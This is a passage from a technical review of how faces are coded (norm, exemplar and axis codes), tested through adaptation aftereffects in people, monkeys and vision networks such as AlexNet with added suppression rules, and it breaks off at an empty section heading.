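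Reducing 4,096 dimensions to two can affect this result. t-SNE, the method used here, is designed to keep near neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances. It can put faces with quite different activations side by side or split one group into several. It also tends to spread out crowded areas and shrink empty ones, so 5 per cent of the map need not correspond to 5 per cent of the original space. The activity of each unit, and of every unit correlated with it, also helps determine where the faces go on the map, so some clustering of the faces that a unit prefers is built in.

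Wang and colleagues checked for distortions. They found similar results with a three-dimensional map, with other t-SNE settings and with two other ways of reducing the dimensions. The people that a unit encoded were also closer together in the full space than the people it did not encode. t-SNE alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the regions.

The checks don't distinguish a region unit from an axis unit, though. Suppose that faces are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on every coordinate. For an axis unit, the two-standard-deviation rule keeps only the faces with the strongest responses, which all lie towards one end of the axis. On a flat map that contains the axis, the root-mean-square distance between these faces is 1.5, compared with 2 for faces chosen at random, so they form a cluster at the edge of the map, as if the unit responded to a region. In 50 dimensions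 the distances are 9.9 and 10, so the selected faces are still closer together, and with enough faces the difference would be statistically significant.

Caricatures of the faces inside a region would be a better test, because only a region unit should eventually stop responding as the faces become more exaggerated. Wang and colleagues showed their network caricatures, but these were artists' drawings of other celebrities. They tested whether a classifier could still use the units' activity to tell people apart, and it could, though less accurately than with photographs.

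### A code that changes during the response

In a feedforward network, a series of morphs gives one response curve per unit. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* describes macaque cells whose face axis switches during the response, so the same series gives at least two curves per cell, one from before the switch and one from after it. In 62 per cent of the cells in one face area, the axis reversed within the two main dimensions of the space used to describe the pictures. Morphing a face along such a cell's early axis would make the response rise with each step early in the recording and fall with each step later. An average over the whole response could show a shallow slope or none, even though the cell was sharply tuned throughout.

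The switch also matters for any readout. A linear decoder trained to reconstruct faces from the early responses failed completely on the late ones, and one trained on the late responses failed on the early ones. When each decoder was used in its own time window, the late decoder identified faces better, provided it had enough cells.

The researchers also ran the axis analysis on AlexNet and found that units in its sixth layer have similar axes for faces and for other objects. The coordinates that describe the pictures come from that same layer, so its units have a single axis by construction, and this result is only a control for the fitting method. It shows that fitting faces and objects separately doesn't by itself produce different axes.

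The researchers liken the reversal to subtracting the component that all faces share, which resembles a norm code that starts late. Subtracting a fixed average would change only a unit's bias, not its axis, so to reverse the axis, the amount subtracted must vary with the face. Inhibition between neighbouring cells would vary in this way, and a recurrent network model with a simple form of this inhibition reproduced the reversal.

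### Choosing faces on which the models disagree

Morphs and caricatures are easy to make, but they may not be the best faces for telling the candidate networks apart. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, searched for more informative ones. They compared six networks that shared the VGG-16 architecture but were trained differently. Two were trained to identify people, one from photographs and the other from synthetic faces. Two were trained to compress and reconstruct the same kinds of picture, one to recover the settings (such as shape, pose and lighting) from which a program had drawn a synthetic face, and one to classify objects. The study tested each network's predictions of how different two faces should look against the judgments of 864 people, who arranged pairs of faces by how dissimilar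 the two faces in each pair seemed.

When the pairs were random synthetic faces seen from the front, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than any other. Guo and colleagues then optimised the faces to create "controversial" pairs, on which the networks made conflicting predictions. On these pairs, the networks that had learned to identify or reconstruct synthetic faces did clearly worse than the other four. The researchers trained every network three times from different random weights, and used one copy to optimise the pairs and another to predict the judgements. This reduces the risk of choosing faces that produce conflicting predictions only because of peculiarities in one training run.

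No single network performed best on every set of faces. On synthetic faces in varied poses, the network that recovered the program's settings and the one that reconstructed photographs did best. On photorealistic faces, the network that identified people from photographs did best, and random pairs were enough to put it ahead. The best layer also varied, from the middle of the network for frontal synthetic faces to the late layers for photorealistic ones. Guo and colleagues treated the layer as part of the readout, choosing it for each participant from the other participants' judgements. Even so, every network fell short of the accuracy that the agreement between people would allow.

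These networks were trained to do different things, and any of them might contain norm, exemplar or axis units. The same search could still compare these codes if an experimenter wrote each one as a set of response functions on the same activations and looked for faces on which their predictions conflict. It would find no such faces for a linear norm unit and an axis unit with the matching bias, so the experimenter would have to change the network's recent exposure to distinguish those two.

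## What aftereffects each code predicts

Psychologists have relied on four patterns of aftereffects to tell norm codes from exemplar codes. All four come from simple assumptions about what exposure does. In a norm code, an adaptor *a* draws the norm μ a fraction β of the way towards itself. The observer then judges every face against the displaced norm, so the apparent position of a test face *x* moves by

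−β(*a* − μ).

Since *x* does not appear in this expression, all faces shift by the same amount in the same direction. A more extreme adaptor produces a larger shift, and adapting to the average face produces none. The shift is parallel to the line through the adaptor and the norm, so it is easiest to detect with test faces that vary along that line.

For an exemplar code, the usual assumption is a row of units spread evenly along a dimension, each of which loses sensitivity in proportion to its response to the adaptor. If the loss is small and the readout averages the units' preferred values, weighted by their responses, the reported value of *x* moves by an amount proportional to

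(*x* − *a*) exp(−(*x* − *a*)²/4σ²),

where σ is the tuning width. The adaptor's own value does not change, and values on either side of it move away from it. The shift is largest at a distance of √2σ and then fades. The average face is an adaptor like any other. If the test face stays at the average and the adaptor becomes more extreme, the aftereffect follows the same curve, first growing and then shrinking.

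Psychologists call the uniform shift *renormalisation* and the push away from the adaptor *local repulsion*.

| Test | Norm code | Exemplar code |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the average face | No aftereffect | Other faces look less average |
| Make the adaptor more extreme | Aftereffect keeps growing | Aftereffect grows, then shrinks |
| Test faces on both sides of the adaptor | All shift the same way, including the adaptor | Each moves away from the adaptor, which stays put |
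| Compare lines through the norm with lines that miss it | Larger aftereffect on lines through the norm | Equal aftereffects at equal distances |

The debate has largely left out axis codes. As shown earlier, simple suppression changes an axis unit's response by the same amount for every test face. The predictions in the norm column therefore also apply to axis units, with their own zero points in place of the norm. If those zero points lie near the average face, none of the four tests can distinguish an axis code from a norm code.

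### Anti-faces and lines that miss the average

In 2001 Leopold's group measured how much of Adam's face a morph had to contain before people could name him. On a scale from the average face (0 per cent) to Adam (100 per cent), the threshold was 11 per cent. Participants then looked for five seconds at an 80 per cent anti-face, which lies on the opposite side of the average from the original face. After anti-Adam, the threshold for Adam fell by 12.5 points, to just on the anti-Adam side of the average. People who had viewed an anti-face also gave the average face the name of the opposite face on more than 60 per cent of trials, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A non-matching anti-face, such as anti-Jim before a morph of Adam, made recognition slightly worse. The aftereffect survived eye movements that shifted the image by up to 6 degrees on the retina, so fatigue in cells that respond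 to local edges is unlikely to explain it.

Leopold's group concluded that the visual system encodes faces relative to their average. But a weak version of Adam lies between anti-Adam and Adam, so pushing its appearance away from anti-Adam also pushes it towards Adam. As Ross notes, several authors later pointed out that an exemplar code could therefore also explain the result.

Rhodes and Jeffery added a control for this in 2006. For each target face, they made a second adaptor that was as far from the target as the anti-face but not opposite it, so the morphs between this adaptor and the target lay on a line that did not pass through the average face. If adaptation only pushed faces away from the adaptor, it should have helped people recognise the target equally on both lines. Ross and Palmeri report that thresholds after adaptation were significantly lower on the lines through the average,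 which Rhodes and Jeffery took to mean that the code must refer to a norm. Jeffery, Rhodes and colleagues found the same difference in children aged seven to nine.

Other experiments that Ross reviews matched the norm code's remaining predictions. When Leopold and Bondar replaced the anti-face with the average face, the aftereffect almost disappeared. Susilo's group found that aftereffects grew almost linearly as the adaptor moved away from the average. Robbins and colleagues had people adapt to a face with its eyes raised by 20 pixels, then judge faces with the eyes raised by up to 50. All the faces looked closer to the undistorted one than before, even those more extreme than the adaptor, which local repulsion should have made look more distorted. Webster and MacLeod rank the agreement between aftereffects and norm codes among the most important principles to come out of this research.

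### Three codes in one model

Almost all of this reasoning rested on diagrams with one or two dimensions. Ross, Deroche and Palmeri (2014), in *Not Just the Norm*, tested it by building the codes into working models that performed the participants' task. The simulation had four parts:

1. **Input.** Each face is a vector of coordinates. In one version the coordinates are random draws from a normal distribution, and in the other they are the principal components of real face images. Every model receives the same vectors.
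2. **Middle layer.** This is the only part that differs between models. It contains exemplar units, distance-and-angle norm units (the "traditional" norm model) or pairs of opposed pools.
3. **Output.** Four units, for Adam, Jim, John and Henry, each take a weighted sum of the middle layer's activity. The model learns the weights by the *delta rule*: after each training face, a weight changes by η(*t* − *o*)*r*, where *r* is the middle unit's activity, *o* is the output, *t* is the correct output and η is the learning rate. A further step turns the outputs into the probability of giving each name.
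4. **Adaptation.** The adaptor temporarily lowers each middle unit's maximum response, by more for units that are more similar to it.

The researchers varied the number of dimensions, the tuning width, the strength of adaptation and the step that produces response probabilities. Some settings gave no significant aftereffect, for example because the tuning was too narrow. Each model gave the same qualitative pattern under all the other settings.

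All three models reproduced the 2001 results. The exemplar and two-pool models also reproduced the larger aftereffects on lines through the average, but the traditional norm model did not, probably because its units are tuned to direction. Anti-Adam and a weak version of Adam lie in opposite directions from the norm, so they share few active units. An adaptor off to one side shares more units with the weak Adam, so suppressing those units would produce the larger aftereffect on a line that does not pass through the average. The data that had seemed to require a norm therefore ruled out one kind of norm code but not the exemplar code.

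In his thesis, Ross had already simulated two of the other experiments. All three models reproduced the uniform shift with raised eyes over a wide range of settings. Their aftereffects also centred on the average of the face population, which researchers had treated as unique to norm codes.

### Why exemplars can imitate a norm

Ross and Palmeri attribute the exemplar model's success to its exemplar units, which collectively carry information about the average and are broadly tuned when the space has many dimensions.

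A simplified calculation shows how these properties produce a norm-like shift. Suppose that the stored faces are normally distributed around μ with standard deviation τ on each coordinate, and that the readout is the average position of the stored faces, weighted by their responses. A small amount of adaptation then moves this average in the direction

(*x* − μ)/(1 + σ²/τ²) − (*a* − μ).

When tuning is narrow (σ much smaller than τ), the expression reduces to *x* − *a*, which is local repulsion. When tuning is broad, the first term almost vanishes and leaves −(*a* − μ), the shift that a norm code predicts. In the earlier 50-dimensional example, with σ = 5 and τ = 1, the first term is divided by 26. Ordinary test faces, including the adaptor itself, then all shift in nearly the same direction, because any two faces activate largely the same units. The adaptor most weakens the units on its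 own side of the average, which biases the response to any face that follows.

The same formula accounts for the larger aftereffects on lines through the average, because broad tuning makes the shift run parallel to such a line. The formula also predicts that the average face is a poor adaptor. Adapting to it shifts other faces outwards, but for weak morphs this shift is only a few per cent as large as the one after adapting to an ordinary face. Leopold's group found a slight effect in this direction, with thresholds falling by 2.4 points after adaptation to the average, compared with 11 points after adaptation to anti-faces.

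An exemplar code also predicts that the aftereffect grows as the adaptor becomes more extreme, but only up to a point. In this calculation, the aftereffect on the average face peaks when the adaptor is about σ away from the average. With σ = 5, the peak is slightly closer to the average than an ordinary face, which lies about 7 units away, and an adaptor twice as far out as an ordinary face would have only a tenth of the peak effect. With σ = 10, the same adaptor would still have 87 per cent of the peak effect. Growth across the range of natural faces is therefore compatible with either code, and how far the aftereffect keeps growing under an exemplar code depends on the tuning width σ, which nobody has measured independently.

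### Evidence for local repulsion

In *Similar neural adaptation mechanisms underlying face gender and tilt aftereffects*, Zhao, Seriès and colleagues (2011) looked for the decline by using more extreme faces than earlier studies had. They started from tilt, for which local repulsion is well established. A vertical line looks most tilted after adaptation to a line about 10 degrees away, and the aftereffect weakens at larger angles. They fitted a model with bell-shaped tuning to the tilt data, then modified it for facial gender. The model's aftereffects declined only for adaptors more masculine or feminine than those in earlier experiments.

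They then made a series of morphs that extended 2.5 units on either side of the midpoint, where one unit was the distance between the average male and female faces. Participants adapted to one face for 30 seconds, with five-second refreshers between trials, and classified nearly androgynous faces as male or female. As the adapting face moved further from the midpoint, the aftereffect grew and then shrank in all six participants, and on average it was significantly smaller at 2.5 units than at 1.5. The curve had the same shape when the adapting and test faces came from different sets of photographs, and when the test face was half as wide and half as high as the adapting face.

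The sample was small, however, and included two of the researchers. The most extreme faces also had unnatural details, such as dark ears on the feminine ones, which might have made them weaker adaptors. Zhao and colleagues answer that the faces at 1.5 and 2.5 units look fairly similar, and that for two participants the decline began among faces that most people would consider natural. They do not extend their conclusion to identity or distortion. In their account, the norm is only the boundary between "male" and "female" in the participant's task, so it is part of the readout.

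Another weakness of a task with two answers is that it measures only where the boundary between the answers lies, and both codes predict that adapting to a male face will move it towards the male side. With three answers there are two boundaries. If the adaptor sits on one of them, local repulsion should leave that boundary where it is and move the other, while a uniform shift should move both. Storrs and Arnold (2012), in *Not all face aftereffects are equal*, used a three-answer task to compare gender and distortion aftereffects, and found different results for the two. *Norms are Not the Norm* (Storrs, 2015) reports that the gender aftereffects were consistent with local repulsion, but the distortion aftereffects did not neatly fit either pattern. In a second task, participants compared faces shown in parts of the visual field that had adapted differently, and the aftereffects for both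 gender and identity were consistent with local repulsion. So were Storrs's results for tilt and for the aspect ratio of shapes.

These results conflict with the uniform shift that Robbins and colleagues found for raised eyes. Distortion and gender may involve different codes. Zhao and colleagues point out that people see faces of varying masculinity every day but have no experience of faces with eyes near the hairline, so artificial distortions may engage other mechanisms. Alternatively, the formula above suggests that a single exemplar code could produce both patterns if its tuning is narrow relative to the variation in gender but broad relative to the variation in eye height.

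A norm code can also account for an aftereffect from the average face if it includes the third channel that Jeffery, Burton and colleagues propose. With only two opposed pools, adapting to the average weakens both equally and leaves the balance between them unchanged, so there should be no aftereffect. With the third channel, adapting to the average would weaken that channel, and fewer faces would then look average. Alternating between opposite extremes would weaken the outer two channels, and more faces would look average. However, a participant who became stricter or more lenient about calling a face average would produce similar results without any change in the channels.

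### The dispute over facial age

Age is unusually useful for distinguishing a uniform shift from local repulsion, because people can estimate the age of any face as a number. In *Adding Years to Your Life (or at Least Looking Like It)*, O'Neil, Mac and colleagues (2014) asked students to estimate the ages of 80 people between 18 and 89, before and after adapting to a set of ten other faces. The test faces looked about two years older after students adapted to faces with an average age of 34, and about two and a half years younger after they adapted to faces with an average age of 65. The size of the shift did not change measurably with the age of the test face. Adapting to middle-aged faces, matched to the age at which observers divided "young" from "old" (47 on average), had no significant effect. They concluded that the code for age is norm-based.

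Storrs (2015), in *Facial Age Aftereffects Provide Some Evidence for Local Repulsion*, reanalysed their data. The original analysis had fitted straight lines to the age estimates themselves, which depend mostly on how old the faces are, and found that adding higher-order terms explained almost no further variance. Storrs objected that curves with such terms do not have the shape of local repulsion either. She instead took the change in each face's estimated age and compared a straight line with the derivative of a Gaussian, the shape of local repulsion. The two fitted about equally well after young and middle-aged adaptors, but the repulsion curve was clearly better after old adaptors, by 14 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. She also noted that the lines explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in the shifts. That doesn't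 count against renormalisation, because renormalisation predicts a constant shift and variance explained measures improvement over a constant.

In their reply, *Model Fitting Versus Curve Fitting*, O'Neil, Mac and colleagues (2015) objected that Storrs had let each curve take any centre and width. Her best curve for the young adaptors changed sign at an age of −5, so it predicted a shift in the same direction at every real age, much as a norm code does. Its width was 48 years, compared with 6.5 for the curve fitted after middle-aged adaptors. O'Neil and colleagues then required the repulsion curve to change sign at the adaptor's age and to have the same height and width in all three conditions. A renormalisation model with only one free parameter now fitted better, with a typical error of 2.66 years, compared with 2.90 for repulsion and 3.08 for no aftereffect.

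The objection to free curves is sound, but the constraints assume evenly spread units. If stored ages instead cluster around a middle value, the formula above puts the point of no change farther from the middle than the adaptor is, which is where Storrs's fits put it for both young and old adaptors. This doesn't require any unit to prefer an age of −5. Still, if the middle is 47, the fit for young adaptors implies a tuning width about 1.8 times the spread of stored ages, and the fit for old adaptors about 0.9 times. A single exemplar code would therefore be hard to match to both fits, though the data are noisy enough that the difference may mean little. The experiment is good evidence against narrow repulsion centred on the adaptor, but it can't distinguish a norm code from broadly tuned exemplars. O'Neil and colleagues themselves say that changing the number and width of the channels gradually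 turns the normalisation and repulsion models into each other.

### Checking the analysis on a known code

A broadly tuned exemplar code can produce all four patterns in the norm column over at least part of the range, so none of them establishes a norm code. Results in the exemplar column are more informative. Shifts in opposite directions on the two sides of an adaptor, or aftereffects that shrink as adaptors become more extreme, count against the simple norm codes as long as the faces are natural enough to engage the same units. The larger aftereffects on lines through the average are useful mainly as evidence against the traditional norm model.

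*Model recovery* shows in advance how much a test can establish. The experimenter simulates data from a known code, using the planned adaptors, test faces, number of trials and amount of noise, then runs the planned analysis on these data without specifying which code produced them. Repeating this many times for each code and for a range of plausible settings gives a table of how often the analysis identifies each code correctly and which code it selects when it is wrong.

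An analysis that reports an exemplar code only if the shift changes direction among the test faces can mistake an exemplar code with broad tuning for a norm code. This can happen even with perfect data, so adding participants would not help. For example, if the adaptor is one standard deviation from the average on some dimension, the formula for clustered exemplars predicts that the shift changes direction at 1 + σ²/τ² standard deviations. If the test faces extend to three standard deviations, this point falls within their range only if σ is less than about 1.4τ, and the analysis would misclassify any exemplar code with broader tuning.

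The table also shows how much a result should change the probability of each code. Suppose an analysis classifies 95 per cent of simulated norm datasets as "norm", but also 80 per cent of simulated exemplar datasets. Someone who initially thought the two codes equally likely should then raise the probability of a norm code to only 54 per cent after a "norm" result. Neither side's paper in the age dispute reports such a check. One could run it by simulating 80 test faces, three sets of adaptors and an error of two to three years per face, then applying both Storrs's free curves and O'Neil and colleagues' constrained ones.

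Model recovery tests an analysis only on the codes that someone has simulated. An analysis that reliably separates two opposed pools from exemplars might still misclassify a three-channel code. With an artificial network, an experimenter can make the check more like the real experiment by feeding the network's actual activations into an added layer of exemplar or norm units. The experimenter then applies the same adaptation rule and readout as in the main test and sees whether the analysis identifies the added layer's code.

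## Adding adaptation to a trained vision network

Researchers can't directly see what exposure does to the cells behind a person's judgement of a face, but in an artificial network they can set the effect themselves by writing a rule for how a unit's past activity changes its present response. Vinken and colleagues added such a rule to an AlexNet already trained on photographs of objects, then tested the network in experiments that others had done on monkeys, rats and people.

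### The suppression state

Every unit outside AlexNet's output layer gets a suppression state *s*. At each time step *t*, two equations update the state and the response *r*:

*s*ₜ = α*s*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)*r*ₜ₋₁

*r*ₜ = max(0, *w*·*x*ₜ + *b* − β*s*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the activity arriving from the layer below, and *w* and *b* are the frozen weights and bias. The state is a running average of the unit's own past responses. With α = 0.96, it keeps 96 per cent of its old value at each step and adds 4 per cent of the latest response. β = 0.7 sets how much of the state the unit subtracts from its input. In the face experiments the network received an adaptor for 100 steps, uniform grey for 10 steps and then a test image. Vinken and colleagues matched one step to 50 milliseconds when they compared the network with monkey neurons. On that scale the adaptor lasts five seconds, as in Leopold's experiment.

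For a first-layer unit, *w*·*x* + *b* might be 10 while the adaptor is on. The unit starts with no suppression and responds at 10. By the eleventh step its state has grown to 3.0 and its response has dropped to 7.9. By the hundredth step both are about 5.9 and hardly change any more. If the grey image does not drive the unit at all, the unit stops responding during the gap and its state shrinks by 4 per cent a step, reaching 3.9 when the test image appears. The unit then subtracts 0.7 × 3.9, or 2.7, from whatever the test image would have evoked, so the rule in effect lowers the unit's bias temporarily. The adaptor now evokes 7.3 instead of 10, an image that used to evoke 5 evokes 2.3, and one that used to evoke 2 evokes nothing.

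### Repetition and novelty

When the network was shown two faces in succession, the average response in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) was lower if the second face repeated the first. The difference was 0.07 on a scale normalised to peak activity, compared with 0.11 for neurons in a macaque face area. Varied natural images gave a considerably larger difference than computer-generated faces, probably because the faces evoked such similar activity that each one reduced the response to other faces almost as much as the response to its own repetition.

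Vinken and colleagues also ran an "oddball" sequence, in which one image appears 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. The rare image evoked the larger response, and the difference grew from layer to layer, much as it does between an early and a later visual area in rats. In the higher layers, the rare image also evoked more activity than it did in a control sequence of ten images that each appeared 10 per cent of the time. This is because the other nine images in the control sequence together suppress more of the units that respond to it. The network has no mechanism for expectation, but a difference like this can look like a signal of surprise because the image is equally rare in both sequences.

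### Two readouts of facial gender

For the aftereffect experiments, Vinken and colleagues made 101 morphs from an average male face (0 per cent) to an average female face (100 per cent). For each layer, they trained a logistic regression classifier, which converts a weighted sum of the layer's activations into the probability that a face is female. They trained it only on the unadapted network's responses to the morphs, then applied it unchanged to the adapted network. The reported boundary is the morph level at which a curve fitted to these probabilities crosses one half.

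After exposure to the average male face, the boundary in fc7 (the last layer before the output) moved about 30 points towards male, so a 20 per cent morph now counted as neutral. The boundary moved towards the adaptor in every layer, and shifted further in later layers. Exposure to the 50 per cent face didn't move it.

Either a norm code or an exemplar code could produce all of that, but the slope of the curve is more informative. In fc7, adapting to the neutral face made the curve 29 per cent steeper, so faces on the male side looked more male and faces on the female side more female. Vinken and colleagues count this against renormalisation, because a norm that is already at the adaptor would not shift. But the slope fell by 3 per cent in the first convolutional layer (conv1), and it rose by 9 to 31 per cent in the layers between conv1 and fc7.

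Their second readout was partial least squares regression, a linear method that predicted the morph level from four weighted combinations of activations. They again fitted it before adaptation, then compared how fast the predicted level changed with the real level before and after adaptation. In fc7, adaptation spread the predictions out near the adaptor and moved them closer together far from it. A push away from the adaptor on both sides would widen the spacing near it, while a uniform shift would leave the spacing unchanged, so both readouts indicate local repulsion in the late layers.

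Some units in AlexNet's fc7 layer respond most strongly partway along the series of morphs, but this does not mean that AlexNet stores exemplars. These units are still rectified weighted sums, and nothing in the network compares a face with a stored case.

The same method gave a tilt aftereffect. Adapting to a grating tilted 29 degrees to the right moved the boundary between left and right tilt by 10 degrees in conv5. Vinken and colleagues could not measure this aftereffect in the fully connected layers, where gratings tilted 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right evoke nearly the same activity. They attribute this similarity to AlexNet's training, which included mirror images of the photographs. No readout could have detected a shift in the boundary from a layer with no information about the direction of tilt.

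### Aftereffects inherited from earlier layers

The worked example above used a first-layer unit because its input, the image, does not adapt. Units in later layers receive input from units that do adapt. Suppose that a second-layer unit has no suppression state and adds the responses of two first-layer units, P and Q. Image A drives only P and image B drives only Q, each at 8, so the second-layer unit responds to either image at 8. Exposure to A then reduces P's response by 2, so the second-layer unit responds to A at 6 and still responds to B at 8. Someone recording only from the second-layer unit would see suppression specific to image A and might wrongly attribute it to a change in that unit.

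In AlexNet's conv1, how much a unit adapted depended on how strongly the adaptor had driven it, as follows from the equations. This relation weakened in later layers. In fc6 and fc7, units that two adaptors had driven equally were still suppressed more, on average, when the test image repeated the adaptor. Physiologists had found the same effect in macaque neurons. It had seemed hard to reconcile with fatigue in single cells, because a fatigued cell should respond less to everything.

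Vinken and colleagues separated a layer's own adaptation from what it inherits by putting the rule in one layer at a time. Lower responses and a shifted gender boundary appeared in the layer with the rule. Three other effects appeared only in the layers after it, which had no suppression of their own:

- some units responded more after adaptation than before
- the peaks of tuning curves moved
- discrimination improved near the adaptor.

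The higher responses probably come from weaker inhibition. A unit that prefers male faces may receive negative weights from units that respond to female faces, so suppressing those units with a female adaptor leaves it more active. In the full network, the fc7 units with the strongest preference for male faces responded more after neutral and female adaptors. Tuning peaks in the last layers moved towards the adaptor for about half of the adaptors. These shifts occurred while the units' weights were frozen, although a neurophysiologist who saw such a shift in one cell might infer that the cell's preferred face had changed.

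The improved discrimination near the adaptor gave the impression of local repulsion, but the improvement never appeared in the first layer with suppression. An effect attributed to a late layer's "code" can therefore come from adaptation in earlier layers passing through the late layer's weights. To test for this in a network, one can record a layer's inputs before exposure and feed them back in afterwards, so that only the layer's own suppression differs.

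### Subtracting, scaling and moving the norm

Vinken and colleagues' rule subtracts from a unit's response after exposure. Exposure could instead multiply the response by some fraction. The usual exemplar predictions rely on this kind of scaling, and Alink and colleagues' imaging data favoured it. Exposure could also move the norm. A small example shows how much this choice affects the results.

Let *x* be a face's position on a scale from −10 (very feminine) to 10 (very masculine), with the average face at 0. Two opposed units respond at 10 + *x* and 10 − *x*. The readout divides the difference between them by their sum and multiplies by 10, which gives exactly *x* before adaptation. The adaptor is a face at 5, so it drives the units at 15 and 5. Now apply three rules:

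- **Subtraction.** Each unit loses a fifth of its response to the adaptor, which is 3 for one unit and 1 for the other, whatever the test face.
- **Scaling.** Each unit loses 2 per cent of its sensitivity for every point of its response to the adaptor, so the units keep 70 and 90 per cent of their responses.
- **Moving the norm.** The norm goes a fifth of the way to the adaptor, from 0 to 1, and both units now respond to *x* − 1.

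The table gives the shift in the reported value. In the last column the adaptor is the average face.

| Rule | Test at −5 | Test at 0 | Test at 5 | Test at 8 | Test at 5, average adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | −2.5 | −1.25 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.25 |
| Scaling | −0.88 | −1.25 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Moving the norm | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The first row matches the usual predictions for an exemplar code and the bottom row matches those for a norm code, even though every row uses the same two units and readout. Scaling gives a result close to the bottom row, except that the shift varies in size. Subtraction produces repulsion here because it lowers the units' total activity from 20 to 16, and the readout divides by that total. If the readout instead took half the difference between the units, subtraction would also shift every face by −1.

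To find out which changes in fc7 and the other layers of a trained AlexNet mattered, Vinken and colleagues replaced all the effects of suppression with a scaling rule. They multiplied each unit's unadapted activations by a constant chosen to match its average response after adaptation. The gender boundary moved even further than in the original model. However, discrimination now improved for the faces furthest from the adaptor and not for those close to it, so the sign of local repulsion was gone.

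The time course of suppression is another assumption. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* also tried a state that sums two running averages, one slow (α = 0.96) and one fast (α = 0.75), with β lowered to 0.15. This was meant to match the original rule over short intervals but suppress less over long ones. The direction of an aftereffect can also depend on the mechanism. The recurrent model of early visual cortex in *Short-Term Attractive Tilt Aftereffects Predicted by a Recurrent Network Model* predicted that a briefly delayed test line would appear tilted towards the adaptor, the reverse of the classical effect, and experiments with human observers confirmed this. Vinken and colleagues place the reversal in the first 50 to 100 milliseconds after exposure and acknowledge that a feedforward network with suppression does not account for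 it.

A result from an adapted network depends on both how the network encodes features and which adaptation rule the researcher chose. Reporting the result for several plausible rules would show how much of it is due to the encoding.

### Comparing rules on objects seen after noise

One way to choose between rules is to test which of them is useful. Vinken and colleagues hid drawings in visual noise. Fifteen participants recognised 9.3 percentage points more drawings when they had first seen the same noise alone than when they had first seen a blank. The researchers also trained a small network on a version of this task, with α and β free to vary, so that it could learn to suppress repeated input, enhance it or ignore the past. It learned suppression, strongest in its first two layers, and reached 97.9 per cent accuracy, against 74.8 per cent for a network with no suppression state. But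 to match the size of the human benefit with AlexNet, they had to reduce β from 0.7 to 0.1, so one value evidently doesn't suit every experiment.

*Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation* (Brands, Oz and colleagues, 2026) extended the task. Its 21 participants saw noise for 1.5 seconds, a grey screen for 134 milliseconds and then, for half a second, a handwritten digit (3, 6, 8 or 9) embedded in noise. The first noise pattern was the same as the second, different from it, or replaced by a blank. The digit's contrast varied from 50 to 90 per cent. At the two highest contrasts, participants were more accurate after the same noise than after different noise or a blank. At 70 per cent either kind of noise helped, and at the two lowest contrasts neither did. Participants answered faster after either kind of noise than after a blank.

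The researchers also recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) and trained a classifier to identify the digit from it. Accuracy was at chance after a blank and above chance after either kind of noise, but it was significantly higher than after the blank only for the same noise.

They then trained networks with three convolutional layers on the task, comparing three adaptation mechanisms. The first was Vinken and colleagues' subtraction. The second, which they call divisive normalisation, multiplies a unit's input by a factor that shrinks as its past activity builds up. In the third, lateral recurrence, each unit also receives the previous activity of other units in its layer. Networks with each mechanism learned to benefit from being shown the same noise first. But when the adaptor lasted a single time step, the benefit was largest for faint digits, the opposite of the human pattern.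 When the adaptor lasted 15 steps, followed by one blank step and five steps of the test image, networks with subtraction or divisive normalisation benefited little at low contrast, much as people do. Lateral recurrence still helped with faint digits and gave the best overall accuracy, and its units became more active during the adaptor rather than less. Divisive normalisation was the most robust when the researchers moved the noise by a few pixels between adaptor and test.

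Which rules matched the human pattern depended on how long the exposure lasted. An earlier version of the work, *Divisive normalization captures perceptual and neural interaction effects* (Brands, Oz and Groen, 2024), had reached a different result. It used three-step sequences and reported that only the divisive rule captured the human pattern. However, it made the rule's maximum response in the first layer depend on the digit's contrast, so some of the effect of contrast was built in. *Temporal adaptation aids object recognition in deep convolutional neural networks* compares four mechanisms on noise, occlusion and novelty detection, and likewise concludes that the best one depends on the task and the images.

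The human results may not reflect adaptation. *Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation* appeared in eLife in 2026 as a reviewed preprint, before any revision, and one of the reviews published with it offers simpler explanations. After such a short gap, a participant could find the digit by noticing which pixels had changed. Noise of any kind, unlike a blank, also signals that the test is about to appear, which could explain the faster answers. The EEG responses to the same and to different noise diverged only after more than 300 milliseconds, late enough to reflect a decision rather than sensory processing. The reviewer also objects to the readout, an EEG classifier trained on all three kinds of trial together. Two thirds of those trials had a noise adaptor, so the classifier was likely to do worse on the blank trials whatever the brain was representing. Training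 it on digits without noise would remove that bias.

Another reviewer pointed out that divisive normalisation usually divides a unit's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. The version in these networks uses only the unit's own past activity, so it is a scaling rule as defined above. The same reviewer doubted that the network results clearly rule out lateral recurrence, because the accuracy of the network with lateral recurrence was close to the ceiling, which might have hidden a human-like pattern.

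None of these noise experiments tests for a norm, because they measure how many objects people or networks recognise, not which way a reported value shifts. A limited search found no study that runs the four norm-versus-exemplar tests on a trained network with more than one readout. Lotter and colleagues measured responses to caricatures without an adaptor. Vinken and colleagues came closest, with two readouts, but their morphs ranged only from the average male face to the average female face. That range is too short to test for the decline that Zhao and colleagues found with more extreme faces. The morphs also all lay on one line, so the experiment could not compare lines that pass through the average face with lines that miss it.

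## How the decoding rule changes the aftereffect

Vinken and colleagues found local repulsion in AlexNet's late layers with both of their readouts of facial gender. Readouts can also disagree, because the same units, adapted in the same way, can show repulsion, a nearly uniform shift or no aftereffect, depending on the rule that turns their activity into a value.

Descriptions of face codes tend to include a decoding rule without presenting it as a separate assumption. For an exemplar code, Webster and MacLeod give the example of identifying a face by the most active channel in a highly selective set. For a norm code, the usual rule compares two opposed pools. Testing one description against the other therefore changes both the units' tuning and the readout. Emery and Webster (2018), in *Inferring the neural representation of faces from adaptation aftereffects*, varied them separately. Their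 model passes a stimulus between −1 and 1 through channels of adjustable number and width, then decodes it from either the channels' relative activity or their labels. They concluded that the difference between norm and exemplar codes sometimes depends less on the number of channels than on how their outputs are decoded. Their conference abstract describes the models but doesn't report the sizes of the aftereffects. A small example with five channels shows how decoding can matter more than the number of channels.

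### The main rules

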